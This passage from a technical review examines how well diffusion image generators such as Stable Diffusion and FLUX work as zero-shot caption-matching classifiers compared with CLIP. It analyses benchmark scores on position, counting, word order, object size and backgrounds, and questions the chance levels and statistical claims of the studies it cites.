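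The study has 14 position tasks, and the table leaves out four with only 15 or 20 items. The COCO and GQA tasks accompany What'sUp and use everyday photographs. Their captions give either one object's place in the frame or the relation between two objects. In SPEC's absolute task, the captions place an object in one of nine parts of the picture.

| Position task, % correct | Chance | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3-m | Best of five CLIP models |
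|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp A | 25 | 28 | 27 | 28 | 34 |
| What'sUp B | 25 | 27 | 28 | 37 | 31 |
| COCO, one object | 50 | 48 | 42 | 54 | 49 |
| COCO, two objects | 50 | 52 | 47 | 55 | 53 |
| GQA, one object | 50 | 49 | 49 | 54 | 48 |
| GQA, two objects | 50 | 47 | 53 | 56 | 55 |
| SPEC, absolute | 11 | 15 | 12 | 24 | 14 |
| SPEC, relative | 25 | 30 | 29 | 43 | 30 |
| VisMin, relations (text score) | 25 | 19 | 13 | 44 | 9 |
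| CLEVR, spatial | 50 | 49 | 51 | 59 | 54 |

Stable Diffusion 3-m beats the best CLIP model on nine of the ten rows, though often narrowly. The older versions mostly score within a few points of chance or below it. Over all 14 tasks, where guessing would average 33 per cent, Stable Diffusion 1.5 averages 33, 2.0 averages 34 and 3-m averages 42, while the CLIP models average between 27 and 32. The advantage on position therefore comes from Stable Diffusion 3-m alone.

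Leading CLIP does not make Stable Diffusion 3-m reliable. Suppose a model either detects the relation or guesses. If its accuracy is $a$ and chance is $g$, it detects the relation on a share

$$k = \frac{a-g}{1-g}$$

of the items. For Stable Diffusion 3-m, this gives about 25 per cent on VisMin, 24 on SPEC's relative task, 16 on What'sUp B and 4 on What'sUp A. Even on SPEC, it picks a wrong relation more often than the right one. It does much better on pictures that it generated itself, but a camera above a robot's table doesn't supply those.

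Better image quality doesn't guarantee a better score either. Jeong and colleagues also tested FLUX on the same 14 tasks, and it averaged 34 per cent, about the same as guessing. They treat this result as exploratory, partly because FLUX is a distilled model, trained to generate pictures in fewer steps.

The older models may encode more about position than their denoising errors show. Discffusion scores a caption by the attention between its words and the picture instead of by the error. On the CLEVR task, it raised Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 49 to 70 per cent and version 2.0 from 51 to 63. On the one-object COCO task, they rose from 48 to 69 and from 42 to 59 respectively. But both fell to 26 per cent on SPEC's relative task, so the gain did not extend to every task. An attention score could also favour certain words regardless of the picture, and these results don't rule that out.

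Pearson and colleagues found no sign of spatial understanding in an untuned diffusion classifier. They tested left and right with five labels, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Across four sets of pictures, the classifier was right 10 to 25 per cent of the time and untuned CLIP 18 to 27 per cent. Both scored below the roughly 33 per cent that a model could get by recognising the shapes alone, so their trouble with the labels apparently went beyond telling left from right.

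They also plotted CLIP's text vectors. The nearest neighbours of "cube left sphere" were the three other labels that combine those shapes with "left" or "right", including the two that contradict it. This helps explain CLIP's failure, but it is weaker evidence about Stable Diffusion, which doesn't rely on a single vector for the whole label.

### Counting scores and their chance levels

There are only four counting tasks, and two of them are tiny. The table separates OpenAI's three CLIP models from the two larger OpenCLIP models because the two groups differ widely.

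| Counting task, % correct | Chance | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3-m | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC | 11 | 20 | 23 | 18 | 25–30 | 42, 47 |
| VisMin (text score) | 25 | 36 | 39 | 26 | 31–37 | 65, 65 |
| EQBench (20 items, text score) | 25 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 25–35 | 40, 50 |
| MMVP (15 items, text score) | 25 | 33 | 13 | 13 | 0–13 | 40, 60 |

The best CLIP model beats every diffusion model on every row, usually by a wide margin. But the wide margins belong to OpenCLIP. On VisMin, Stable Diffusion 2.0 scores slightly higher than all three OpenAI models. (Another table in the same paper lists 33, 13 and 13 per cent for the diffusion models on VisMin. Those numbers repeat the MMVP row, so they are probably a copying error.)

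Stable Diffusion 2.0 scores 12 points above chance at counting on SPEC and 14 points above on VisMin, but its position scores average about chance. Version 1.5 shows the same pattern. Only version 3-m could be described as good at position and bad at counting, and even its position scores are modest. The headline comparison depends as much on CLIP's abilities as on those of diffusion models.

### SelfEval's six tasks

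Rambhatla and Misra report much lower scores for counting. They tested SelfEval, their step-by-step estimate of the likelihood, on six caption-selection tasks built from CLEVR, ARO and TIFA (a collection of prompts for testing image generators). For some items, they took a photograph's caption and replaced the correct word, such as a number, with wrong alternatives. The last column gives their results for CLIP ViT-L/14.

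| Task, % correct | Chance | Pixel model, CLIP text | Pixel model, T5 text | Latent model, CLIP text | Latent model, T5 text | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | 50 | 50.4 | 53.3 | 51.0 | 54.1 | 55.4 |
| Colour | 25 | 28.5 | 30.8 | 33.0 | 34.4 | 85.2 |
| Counting | 25 | 22.8 | 25.2 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 67.8 |
| Shape | 33 | 33.2 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 91.1 |
| Spatial relations | 25 | 33.6 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 40.5 |
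| Shuffled words | 20 | – | – | – | 24.3 | 51.0 |

The paper prints no exact scores for shuffled words in its main comparison, and the 24.3 comes from a separate test of SelfEval's settings.

On counting, the four generators score between 22.8 and 26.3 per cent, which is practically the same as guessing. By the same detect-or-guess calculation, the best generator would recognise the number on about 2 per cent of the items, compared with 57 per cent for CLIP.

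The CLIP scores are for the same six tasks but may not be for the same items. Rambhatla and Misra drew 1,000 random items per task for SelfEval, repeated this three times and averaged the results, but they don't state which items they used for CLIP. A different draw could shift a score by a point or two, far less than the 41-point gap in counting. For spatial relations, CLIP leads the best generator by only 4.7 points. If CLIP was also tested on 1,000 items, the standard error of that difference is about 1.8 points, so CLIP's lead is probably real but small.

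The chance level for spatial relations may be too low. Some of these items come from ARO's relation set, which normally offers two captions per item. If a third of the items had two captions and the rest had four, guessing would average 33 per cent, which is almost exactly what three of the generators score.

SelfEval's method probably causes much of the weakness in the table's scores. Its latent model with CLIP text has the same text encoder and image size as Stable Diffusion 2.0, yet it scores 33.8 per cent at recognising shapes, where chance is 33 per cent. Stable Diffusion 2.0, scored with the ordinary denoising error, recognised the shape in rendered scenes 88 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. The two tests use different items, but a gap that large suggests that SelfEval's estimate loses information the model has. The counting scores are therefore poor evidence of what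 diffusion models can recognise.

### How a near-chance score can rank generators

Rambhatla and Misra nevertheless recommend SelfEval for comparing image generators, because it tends to rank them as people do. People compared two generators' pictures for the same prompt and voted on which picture followed it. For counting prompts, they preferred the latent model with T5 to the one with CLIP's encoder by 140 votes to 11. SelfEval also ranks the T5 model higher, at 26.3 per cent to 24.4 per cent.

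Ranking two models correctly requires only that their scores differ in the right direction. Averaging over three samples of 1,000 items reduces the standard error of each score to about 0.8 points, so a small but steady advantage can show up even if both models guess on nearly every item. A reward has to be correct for each individual camera image, so a method that guesses on 98 per cent of images is useless as a reward.

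The evidence for the ranking is also thin. The comparison covers five tasks and two pairs of generators, and in each pair one model uses T5 and the other uses CLIP's encoder. SelfEval's ranking matches the voters' in eight of the ten cases, and both exceptions are for shape. Always choosing the T5 model would match the voters in nine. The difference of 1.9 points for counting is less than twice its standard error if the samples are independent. The paper includes a test of how much the scores vary with the random seed, but the three rows of results repeat those from the experiment on the number of noise samples.

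### Training on controlled pictures

In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) examined how training data affects what a model can generate. They trained small diffusion models from scratch on MOSAIC, a set of computer-drawn scenes. The attribute pictures show a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours. The relation pictures show a brown sphere with a second sphere at one of ten angles around it, and the counting pictures show one to ten identical spheres. The researchers then used separate classifiers to check whether the generated pictures matched the requested colours, angle or number.

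The training sets ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 pictures. Accuracy on attributes and relations stayed above 90 per cent at every size. Counting accuracy was nearly perfect with 2,000 pictures, dropped sharply with 10,000 and 50,000, and recovered with 100,000. With 2,000 pictures, the models counted correctly because almost all the pictures they generated were memorised. The researchers count a generated picture as memorised if its distance to the closest training picture is less than a third of its distance to the second closest. With 10,000, the models could no longer memorise every picture but had not yet learnt to count.

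Crowded scenes are part of what makes counting difficult. When the researchers added objects to the attribute and relation pictures, for a total of up to ten, accuracy with 10,000 training pictures fell on those tasks too, though less than on counting. Larger models were no better at counting with intermediate amounts of training data.

Placing the objects in fixed regions made counting much more accurate. In a version with cars on varied backgrounds, accuracy rose from 70.0 to 99.2 per cent with 10,000 pictures and from 87.2 to 99.8 per cent with 100,000. However, in the basic version of this layout, one object always occupies the first region, two objects occupy the first and second, and so on. A model can then produce the right number by learning which regions to fill, so the improvement may have little to do with counting.

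Counting also got worse during training. With 10,000 pictures, accuracy peaked early, after about 2,000 steps, and then fell as the models drew too few objects, although the pictures stayed sharp and the training loss kept falling. Jeong and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on about 1,500 pictures from SPEC, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The loss fell for both relations and counting, but accuracy rose for relations and fell for counting at several learning rates and sizes of the added weights.

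The loss in these experiments is the same kind of squared error that a matching score uses. A model can reduce this loss while becoming less accurate about the number of objects, which suggests that the number contributes little to the total. But in the MOSAIC runs with 10,000 and 50,000 pictures, the loss on held-out pictures eventually rose, so some of the improvement in training loss came from overfitting. The result therefore doesn't prove that a well-trained model's denoising error is insensitive to the number of objects.

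### Possible causes of the counting weakness

The text encoder is unlikely to be the main cause of Stable Diffusion's low counting scores. Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 share a text encoder, yet OpenCLIP scores 65 per cent to Stable Diffusion's 39 on VisMin's counting test, and 42 to 23 on SPEC's. The encoder's output must contain usable information about number, even if the denoising network fails to use it.

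The MOSAIC experiments test the same idea for generation. Most of the models had no text encoder and received the number as one of ten codes, which a small network turned into a vector. They still failed at counting when trained on intermediate amounts of data. Training the network separately to keep the numbers distinct did not prevent the decline, and replacing it with a frozen CLIP text encoder helped only slightly.

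Captions may also contribute to counting errors, because people seldom state exact numbers when they describe a picture. Jeong and colleagues searched for number words attached to objects in a sample of captions from LAION-2B, a collection of web images used to train many generators. Stable Diffusion 3 is more accurate at drawing a given number of objects when that number is more common in the captions. This is only a correlation, and larger numbers are both rarer and harder to draw.

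MOSAIC allowed a partial test of this explanation. In the skewed training sets, single objects were about 7.5 times as common as groups of ten, but this imbalance made much less difference than the total number of pictures. Web captions also often leave out the number or use a vague phrase like "some dogs". The experiments don't measure the effect of this, because every MOSAIC picture came with the exact number of objects.

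The third explanation, that summing the error over the whole picture hides the effect of the number, remains a conjecture. Suppose a picture of four dogs is scored against the captions "four dogs" and "five dogs". At low noise the four dogs are visible, so neither caption adds much information. At high noise the caption matters more, but "five dogs" doesn't determine where the fifth dog should be. The network's best estimate averages over the possible places, so the wrong caption changes each of them only a little. By contrast, replacing "left" with "right" should change the estimate for two whole objects.

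Fathi and colleagues treat this kind of summing as a source of failure in diffusion classifiers, but they tested it with object size, not number. Summing also doesn't easily explain why Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0 are further above chance at counting than at position. A direct test would map the difference in error between two captions that differ only in the number and check whether that difference is weak and spread out.

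### Why relations are hard to draw but compare well in scoring

Jeong and colleagues also withheld combinations from training. They arranged the 100 combinations of ten colours and ten angles in a square table, then removed up to eight diagonals of ten combinations each, so every colour and every angle still occurred in training. With eight diagonals removed, a model had seen each colour at only two angles. They did the same with colours and numbers, and with the colours of the sphere and the cube.

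Accuracy on the withheld combinations fell as the researchers removed more diagonals, least for attributes, more for counts and most for relations. With half of the combinations removed, the models confused similar colours, such as purple with blue, and typically drew one object too many or too few. When they placed the sphere at the wrong angle, however, the errors were scattered around the circle rather than close to the correct position. The models still drew relations accurately in the combinations they had seen. More training data helped but didn't remove the gap.

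Stable Diffusion 3-m has a similar weakness when it generates pictures. In the 2025 study by Jeong and colleagues, three people accepted 72 per cent of its pictures for prompts with a number, 63 per cent for prompts with two coloured objects, and only 28 per cent for prompts with a spatial relation. CLIP's results largely explain why the model still does relatively well at scoring position. CLIP is at chance on position but well above it on counting, so a diffusion model can be poor at relations and still beat CLIP on them.

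Scoring is also easier than drawing. A generator starts from pure noise and has to put both objects in the right places. A scorer receives a picture that already contains both objects, and in most of these tests the correct caption only has to produce a slightly lower error than one to three alternatives. A weak association between "above" and the upper part of the picture might be enough to score better than chance, but not to place the objects correctly in a new picture.

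The two kinds of test also differ in how familiar their arrangements are to the model. Benchmarks contain many common arrangements, such as a dog under a table, and nobody controlled which of them Stable Diffusion saw in training. MOSAIC's withheld combinations are new to its models by design, but the study tested only whether the models could draw them. Those models predict noise, so they could also score real pictures of the withheld combinations. This would show whether a model can recognise a relation it can't draw.

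## Word order and who does what to whom

"Some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" contain the same words. Recognising the plants, the lightbulb and the surrounding doesn't help to choose between them, and neither caption mentions colours or sizes to match to objects. Only word order indicates which thing is on the outside. A diffusion classifier can use word order only if the text encoder's output depends on it and the image network responds to the difference in that output.

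### How order reaches the picture

Cross-attention does not depend on the order of its tokens. If the encoder gave each word the same vector regardless of its position, the two captions would have identical errors for every picture, however many noise samples were used.

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) built a generator with this defect. They trained diffusion transformers, which use the same kind of network as language models, to draw two shapes from captions such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". In one version, they replaced the text encoder with a table of fixed random vectors, one for each token. That model drew the right colours and shapes but was much worse at matching colours to shapes and at arranging the shapes. Adding a signal for each token's position to these vectors largely fixed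 both problems. An encoder can therefore work for this task without representing grammar, as long as it marks each word's position.

The image network determined the arrangement mainly through two attention heads, which are separate attention computations within a layer. One head responds to the relation word. For "above", its attention is strongest at the top of the grid and fades towards the bottom, which marks the region for the first object in the caption. The other head acts later in denoising and links each object's region to the word for its shape. When the researchers removed the first head's attention to the relation words, accuracy on relations fell from 67 to 33 per cent.

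With T5 as the encoder, the network instead learnt to read the relation and the objects from the vector of a single token, which can contain both because T5 mixes information between words. This method worked about as well on the training phrasing, but accuracy collapsed when the researchers added one filler token to the prompt, so good results with one wording may not carry over to another.

### Winoground by type of swap

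Winoground labels its items by which words in the caption are swapped. Object swaps exchange noun phrases, as in the lightbulb example. Relation swaps exchange verbs, adjectives, prepositions or adverbs, and a few items combine both kinds. The block captions fit either label, because exchanging "red" and "blue" gives the same sentence as exchanging "a red block" and "a blue block".

Li and colleagues compared a diffusion classifier with two contrastive models on each type. Their reported percentages are consistent with subsets of 141, 233 and 26 items, and the standard errors are calculated from those sizes.

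| Text score, % (chance 25) | Items | Stable Diffusion | Standard error, points | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object swaps | 141 | 41.8 | 4.2 | 39.0 | 27.0 |
| Relation swaps | 233 | 25.3 | 2.8 | 26.6 | 25.8 |
| Both | 26 | 69.2 | 9.1 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| All | 400 | 34.0 | 2.4 | 33.0 | 28.2 |

They conclude that the diffusion classifier clearly does better whenever objects change places. But its lead over OpenCLIP could easily be due to chance. It is four items ahead on object swaps and three ahead on the mixed ones, but three behind on relation swaps. The combined lead of seven items out of 167 on the first two groups would exceed twice its standard error only if there were 12 or fewer items that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models' successes were independent, there would be about 80 such items.

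Jeong and colleagues later ran the same test with more models, and the pattern did not repeat.

| Text score, % (chance 25) | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3-m | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Four other CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object swaps | 33 | 39 | 33 | 40 | 28–36 |
| Relation swaps | 33 | 30 | 33 | 27 | 21–27 |
| Both | 54 | 54 | 42 | 58 | 46–81 |
| All | 32 | 36 | 34 | 34 | 27–32 |

Here OpenCLIP is slightly ahead on object swaps, and the diffusion models are ahead on relation swaps, where Li and colleagues found no advantage. The contrastive model CLIP ViT-B/32 scores highest on the mixed items, at 81 per cent.

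Two of the diffusion models score 33 per cent on relation swaps, almost three standard errors above chance, so they probably detect some of these differences. By the detect-or-guess calculation, that score corresponds to detecting the difference on about 11 per cent of the items.

### What the shared text encoder can prove

Because Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 share a text encoder, Li and colleagues infer that the diffusion classifier's advantage must come from better *cross-modal binding*, meaning that it connects the words to the picture more accurately. This inference depends on the classifier having an advantage, and over the whole of Winoground that advantage is only four items.

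Even a large advantage would have more than one possible explanation. Better encoder weights could not explain it, because the encoder is shared. But as in the comparison by Fathi and colleagues, it could still come from Stable Diffusion's access to every token's vector or from differences between the image sides. Li and colleagues say they include the contrastive models for reference only.

Krojer and colleagues also compared which items Stable Diffusion, CLIP and BLIP each got right on Flickr30K captions, ARO attribution and one of ARO's word-order tasks. Because Stable Diffusion is trained to generate pictures, they expected it to succeed on some items that the others missed, even where its overall accuracy was lower. But its correct answers overlapped with those of CLIP and BLIP at least as much as those two models' correct answers overlapped with each other.

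They suspect the text encoder causes the overlap, since Stable Diffusion uses a frozen one from a CLIP model. That could explain the overlap with CLIP but not so easily the overlap with BLIP, which has its own text encoder. A simpler explanation is that some items are easy for almost any model. Either way, averaging a CLIP score with a denoising score would probably correct fewer mistakes than one might hope.

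### Reversed and shuffled captions in ARO

ARO's relation task swaps the two objects in a caption, as in "the grass is eating the horse". Krojer and colleagues got 50.0 per cent for Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same as guessing, and 50.8 and 50.3 per cent for their two CLIP models. Jeong and colleagues got between 48 and 52 per cent for their three diffusion models. A person could reject many of the wrong captions as absurd without seeing the picture, so apparently neither the picture nor the absurdity helps these models.

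The word-order tasks offer the original caption and four shuffled versions. The last three rows of the table use Discffusion's attention score instead of the denoising error.

| Original caption chosen, % (chance 20) | COCO captions | Flickr30K captions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (Krojer and colleagues) | 23.5 | 33.2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 (Krojer and colleagues) | 30.8 | 39.8 |
| CLIP RN50x64 (Krojer and colleagues) | 52.0 | 58.8 |
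| SD 1.5 (Jeong and colleagues) | 23 | 32 |
| SD 2.0 (Jeong and colleagues) | 25 | 34 |
| SD 3-m (Jeong and colleagues) | 16 | 18 |
| SD 1.5, attention score | 72 | 85 |
| SD 2.0, attention score | 58 | 77 |
| SD 3-m, attention score | 17 | 20 |

CLIP RN50x64 scores far higher than every diffusion classifier that uses the denoising error. But a shuffled caption is usually no longer a sentence, so a model can reject it without using the picture. The task may therefore measure knowledge of text more than the ability to match text to a picture.

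The attention scores support this. Scoring matches by attention instead of denoising error raises Stable Diffusion 1.5's accuracy on the Flickr30K captions from 32 to 85 per cent, but lowers its Winoground text score from 32 to 20 per cent, which is below chance. On Winoground, preferring one sentence regardless of the image can't raise the score.

A training experiment by Krojer and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to predict noise well for correct captions and badly for altered ones, such as "Goats keep watch on a herd of men". When they limited how strongly the training could reward bad predictions, the best accuracy on the COCO word-order task was 34.9 per cent. Without the limit, it rose to 63.1 per cent, but accuracy at recognising pet breeds fell from 60.9 per cent before training to 53.2 per cent. Soon afterwards, the model was at chance on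 everything. It had probably learnt to predict noise badly for odd-looking text, whatever the picture showed.

A low score on these tasks is weak evidence too. A scrambled caption about a blue ball and a green chair still mentions a ball and a chair, so it may help the network denoise the picture about as much as the proper sentence does. Such a network could still respond to the difference between two well-formed captions. Stable Diffusion 3-m scores below 20 per cent, which means that it picks shuffled captions slightly more often than chance would. The shared words wouldn't explain that, and the cause isn't clear.

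### T5 and CLIP as text encoders

Rambhatla and Misra also used ARO's shuffled captions, in a task they call text corruption. Their generators with a T5 encoder did better on it than those with a CLIP encoder, and they attribute this to CLIP treating a sentence as a bag of words. But CLIP ViT-L/14 itself scored 51.0 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and one of their generators uses the same text encoder. The encoder's output must therefore contain enough information to recognise many scrambled sentences, whether or not a generator uses that information.

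Their Winoground results allow a cleaner comparison, because they trained both pixel-based generators on the same pictures for the same number of steps. The text score was 17.0 per cent with CLIP's encoder and 28.25 per cent with T5, a difference of 45 items. The T5 model is also larger, with 7.5 billion parameters against 4.2 billion, so the encoder may not account for the whole difference.

The gain is also weaker evidence about word order than its size suggests. The generator with CLIP's encoder scores 17.0 per cent, well below chance, which suggests that it often prefers the same caption for both pictures. The T5 model's score of 28.25 per cent is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance. T5 may have reduced a bias towards certain captions without making the generator reliable at telling who does what to whom. Stable Diffusion 3-m, which also has a T5 encoder, does no better on Winoground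 than Stable Diffusion 2.0, which has only a CLIP encoder.

### What newer generators take from their encoders

T5's output changes when the words are reordered. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) measured this by averaging a text's word vectors and comparing the averages before and after shuffling. Moving blocks of eight words left a cosine similarity of 0.906, and shuffling every word lowered it to 0.729. For T5's input vectors, which it has not yet processed in context, the similarity stayed near 0.90 throughout. These numbers measure how much the output changes, not whether a generator can use that output to determine which object surrounds the other.

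Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, tested what image generators use from the text encoder's output. Their experiments covered Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein, whose text encoder is the language model Qwen3. For each word of a prompt, they collected unrelated sentences with the same word in the same position and averaged the encoder's vectors for that word. The average keeps the word's meaning and position but loses all information about the words around it. They then gave the generator these averages instead of the encoder's normal output.

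All three generators could still draw different pictures for "a white box on a black box" and "a black box on a white box". These captions have the same form as the two about the red and blue blocks. The encoder only has to indicate that "red" is the second word and "blue" the sixth, and the image network can use those positions to put the correct block on top.

Gemma-3, a model that takes both pictures and text, compared pictures made from the averaged vectors with pictures made from the normal encoder output. On most combinations of generator and prompt set, it rated the averaged-vector pictures as no worse in at least 65 per cent of cases, and the normal pictures as no worse in 70 to 90 per cent. On long, detailed prompts, it rated the averaged-vector pictures as no worse in only 41.5 to 57 per cent of cases.

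Ties count as "no worse", so the averaged vectors also pass when both pictures are wrong. This matters for spatial prompts, which Stable Diffusion 3 often gets wrong even with its normal encoder output.

Older generators gave very different results. With averaged vectors, Stable Diffusion 2.1 did as well as normal or better in only 0.2 per cent of cases, and Stable Diffusion XL in 4 per cent. Both use a U-Net, an older network design, instead of a transformer. The averages may have been too unlike the vectors these networks were trained on. But Spingarn and colleagues also compared the two designs with the same frozen T5 encoder on synthetic pictures, and the rates were 68 per cent for the transformer and 26 per cent for the U-Net. U-Nets seem to depend more on the encoder to interpret the sentence. Most of the published Winoground and ARO scores come from U-Nets, so those scores may not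 be a good guide to newer generators.

Others still see the encoder as the bottleneck. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that larger encoders gave higher scores on GenEval, a test of whether generated pictures match their prompts, with no sign of levelling off. Those models had not finished training, and a higher overall score need not come from better use of word order. Wang and colleagues also suspect the encoder, because an extra token so easily disrupted their T5 model. The two views are partly compatible. Wang and colleagues' models learnt faster with T5 than with random vectors, so a good encoder can speed up training even if the finished network needs little more than words and positions.

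All of this evidence concerns drawing, and there is little evidence about scoring for the newer models. Jeong and colleagues tested FLUX only on position and counting, and there seem to be no Winoground or ARO scores for generators that use a language model like Qwen3 as their encoder. In selected examples, Stable Diffusion 3 draws the right arrangement from words and positions alone, but its medium version picks both captions correctly on only 34 per cent of Winoground items. Its low score is therefore unlikely to be caused by the encoder losing the word order.

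## Errors from object size, background and unfamiliar images

A diffusion classifier can pick the wrong one of two captions even if its network has learnt the difference between them. One cause is that the score adds up the error over the whole picture, so error in a large region can outweigh error in the small region where the captions differ. Another is that the network's estimates become less useful on pictures unlike those it generates.

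### Why a small object counts for little

Suppose a block covers 8 by 8 cells of Stable Diffusion 2's 64 by 64 latent grid, or 64 of 4,096 cells, and every cell has an error of 1 under the right caption. The wrong caption raises the error on the block by 5 per cent but happens to lower it everywhere else by 0.2 per cent.

| Region | Cells | Change per cell | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 64 | +5% | +3.2 |
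| Rest of the picture | 4,032 | −0.2% | −8.1 |
| Whole picture | 4,096 | | −4.9 |

The wrong caption has the lower total error, so the classifier chooses it. In general, if the object covers a share $a$ of the picture, the wrong caption raises the error there by a fraction $u$ and lowers it elsewhere by a fraction $v$, the right caption wins only if

$$a\,u > (1-a)\,v.$$

For this block, $u$ has to be more than 63 times $v$. Reversing a stack changes two blocks instead of one, but the rise of 6.4 is still smaller than the fall of 7.9. If a single block were twice as wide and twice as high, the rise would be 12.8 and the fall 7.7, so the right caption would get the better score.

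Even a large background contributes to the mistake only if changing the caption also changes the noise estimate there, because error that is the same under both captions cancels. This can easily happen, since replacing one word can slightly alter what every position receives through cross-attention. A word can also imply a setting, as "boat" implies water. Averaging over more noise samples reduces these effects if they vary randomly between samples, but makes the wrong choice more certain if they consistently favour the wrong caption.

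### Changing a large object or a small one

Fathi and colleagues tested the effect of size in ASOB-Bench, the benchmark they also used for attribute binding. They used scenes from ComCo, an existing set of pictures with two to five objects, one clearly larger than the rest. In one condition, the correct caption names the largest object first, and the wrong caption replaces only that object. In the other, the correct caption names the largest object last, and the wrong caption replaces only a smaller one.

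| Right caption chosen, % (chance 50) | Largest object replaced | Smaller object replaced | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95.3 | 58.5 | 36.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 75.6 | 48.2 | 27.4 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 99.7 | 76.8 | 22.9 |

The detect-or-guess calculation implies that Stable Diffusion 2 detects the replacement on 91 per cent of items when the object is large and 17 per cent when it is small. The same calculation gives 99 and 54 per cent for OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP doesn't add up a denoising error, so its drop must have another cause, such as small objects being harder to recognise. That cause probably explains part of Stable Diffusion's drop too.

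The two conditions differ in word order as well as size, and text encoders tend to give more weight to objects named early. But in scenes with two objects, the replaced object comes first in both conditions, so its place in the caption can't explain a drop in accuracy. The published accuracies are averages over all scenes, so they don't rule out some effect of word order in scenes with more than two objects.

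Fathi and colleagues give two more pieces of evidence that size is responsible. For correct captions, they divided the error on the largest object by the average error on the others at each timestep. This ratio followed nearly the same curve whether the caption named the largest object first or last. For wrong captions, they divided the error on the replaced object by the average error on the others. This ratio stayed above 1 when the replaced object was the largest and fell below 1 when it was small.

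The result for correct captions is more informative. A large region has a larger total error under almost any caption, so the ratio for wrong captions would probably look similar even if the replacement had no effect on the network's output. The classifier uses the difference between the errors under two captions, which neither ratio measures. A more direct test would map this difference for each object and run the two missing combinations of size and word order.

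The error maps have the same limitation. In one scene with a large fork, the map for the wrong caption is brightest on the small replaced object, as expected. Fathi and colleagues argue that the fork still adds enough error to make the wrong caption competitive. But the fork can favor the wrong caption only if its error is lower under that caption than under the right one, so the maps make this explanation plausible but don't prove it.

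The test on Stable Diffusion 3 used a subset of the items. The model performed at chance when the smaller object was replaced, so its drop could hardly have been larger. A similar pattern in two such different networks suggests that the problem isn't specific to one design. However, the networks also differ in training data and size, so the comparison can't show how much each of these contributes.

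### Changing the background

To test backgrounds, Fathi and colleagues used 525 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. The ImageNet-B dataset has versions of each photograph with the same object on a new background. An image generator made some of these backgrounds from the object's class name or an automatic caption, and others have a conflicting colour or texture. The researchers also removed the background altogether.

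| Background | Stable Diffusion 2, % correct | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4 | 97.5 |
| Generated from the class name | 97.0 | 99.6 |
| Generated from an automatic caption | 85.0 | 94.5 |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8 | 92.0 |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4 | 90.1 |
| Removed | 81.3 | 97.1 |

Conflicting colours and textures lower the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 15 and 19 points. The paper's summary gives OpenCLIP's loss as about 2 points, but its results show losses of 5.5 and 7.4, so the diffusion classifier loses a little over two and a half times as much as OpenCLIP. A background made from the class name raises the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points, which also suggests that it uses the background as a clue.

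In the error maps, most of the error lies on the background, even in the original photographs. The ratio of object error to background error is between 0.4 and 0.5 in ordinary scenes and between 0.25 and 0.35 in scenes with conflicting colours or textures. Fathi and colleagues conclude that the background dominates the decision. But if the ratios compare total error rather than error per pixel, an object that covers 30 per cent of the picture would have a ratio of 0.43 even if its error per pixel equalled the background's. Also, only the part of the background error that changes with the class name affects the choice of class.

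An experiment in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) points in the opposite direction. It compared diffusion models trained from scratch on labelled pictures with ordinary image classifiers trained on the same data. One test was Waterbirds, in which most training pictures show water birds on water and land birds on land. The worst group consists of birds on a background that was rare for their type. The ordinary classifier was right on 32.2 per cent of this group, and the diffusion classifier was right on 79.4 per cent.

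They argue that an ordinary classifier can meet its training goal by learning the background, after which training does little to make it learn the bird. A diffusion model has to predict the whole picture, so it must learn both. Adding up the error over a picture is therefore unlikely to force a classifier to rely on the background. The opposite results may come from comparing diffusion models with different classifiers. CLIP models have learnt from a huge variety of pictures, which makes them much harder to beat than a classifier trained only on Waterbirds. Stable Diffusion also learnt from captions that often mention objects together with their usual surroundings.

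One could also count only the error on the objects. *DiFiC* (2024), a method for sorting unlabelled photographs into fine-grained groups, does this when it uses a diffusion model to learn a text vector for each picture. The vector would otherwise also describe the background, because the model has to restore every pixel. The method therefore computes the loss only at positions with high cross-attention. For a matching score, the program would have to use the same positions for both captions, or it would compare errors over different parts of the picture. It would also need a reliable way to find the objects, which cross-attention doesn't always provide.

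Cutting the object out of its background lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 10 points, even though this removes misleading surroundings. The background may have provided useful clues, but a cut-out is also an unusual image for a model trained on complete scenes.

### Testing models on their own pictures

Clark and Jaini found an early sign that unfamiliar images cause errors. When they shrank ImageNet photographs before giving them to Stable Diffusion, its accuracy fell from 61.9 per cent to 34.6 at 64 by 64 pixels and to 15.5 at 32 by 32. Shrinking removes detail, but Imagen's first stage works at 64 by 64 and got 62.7 per cent, so images of that size still contain enough information to classify them. Stable Diffusion seems to have had difficulty with the blur.

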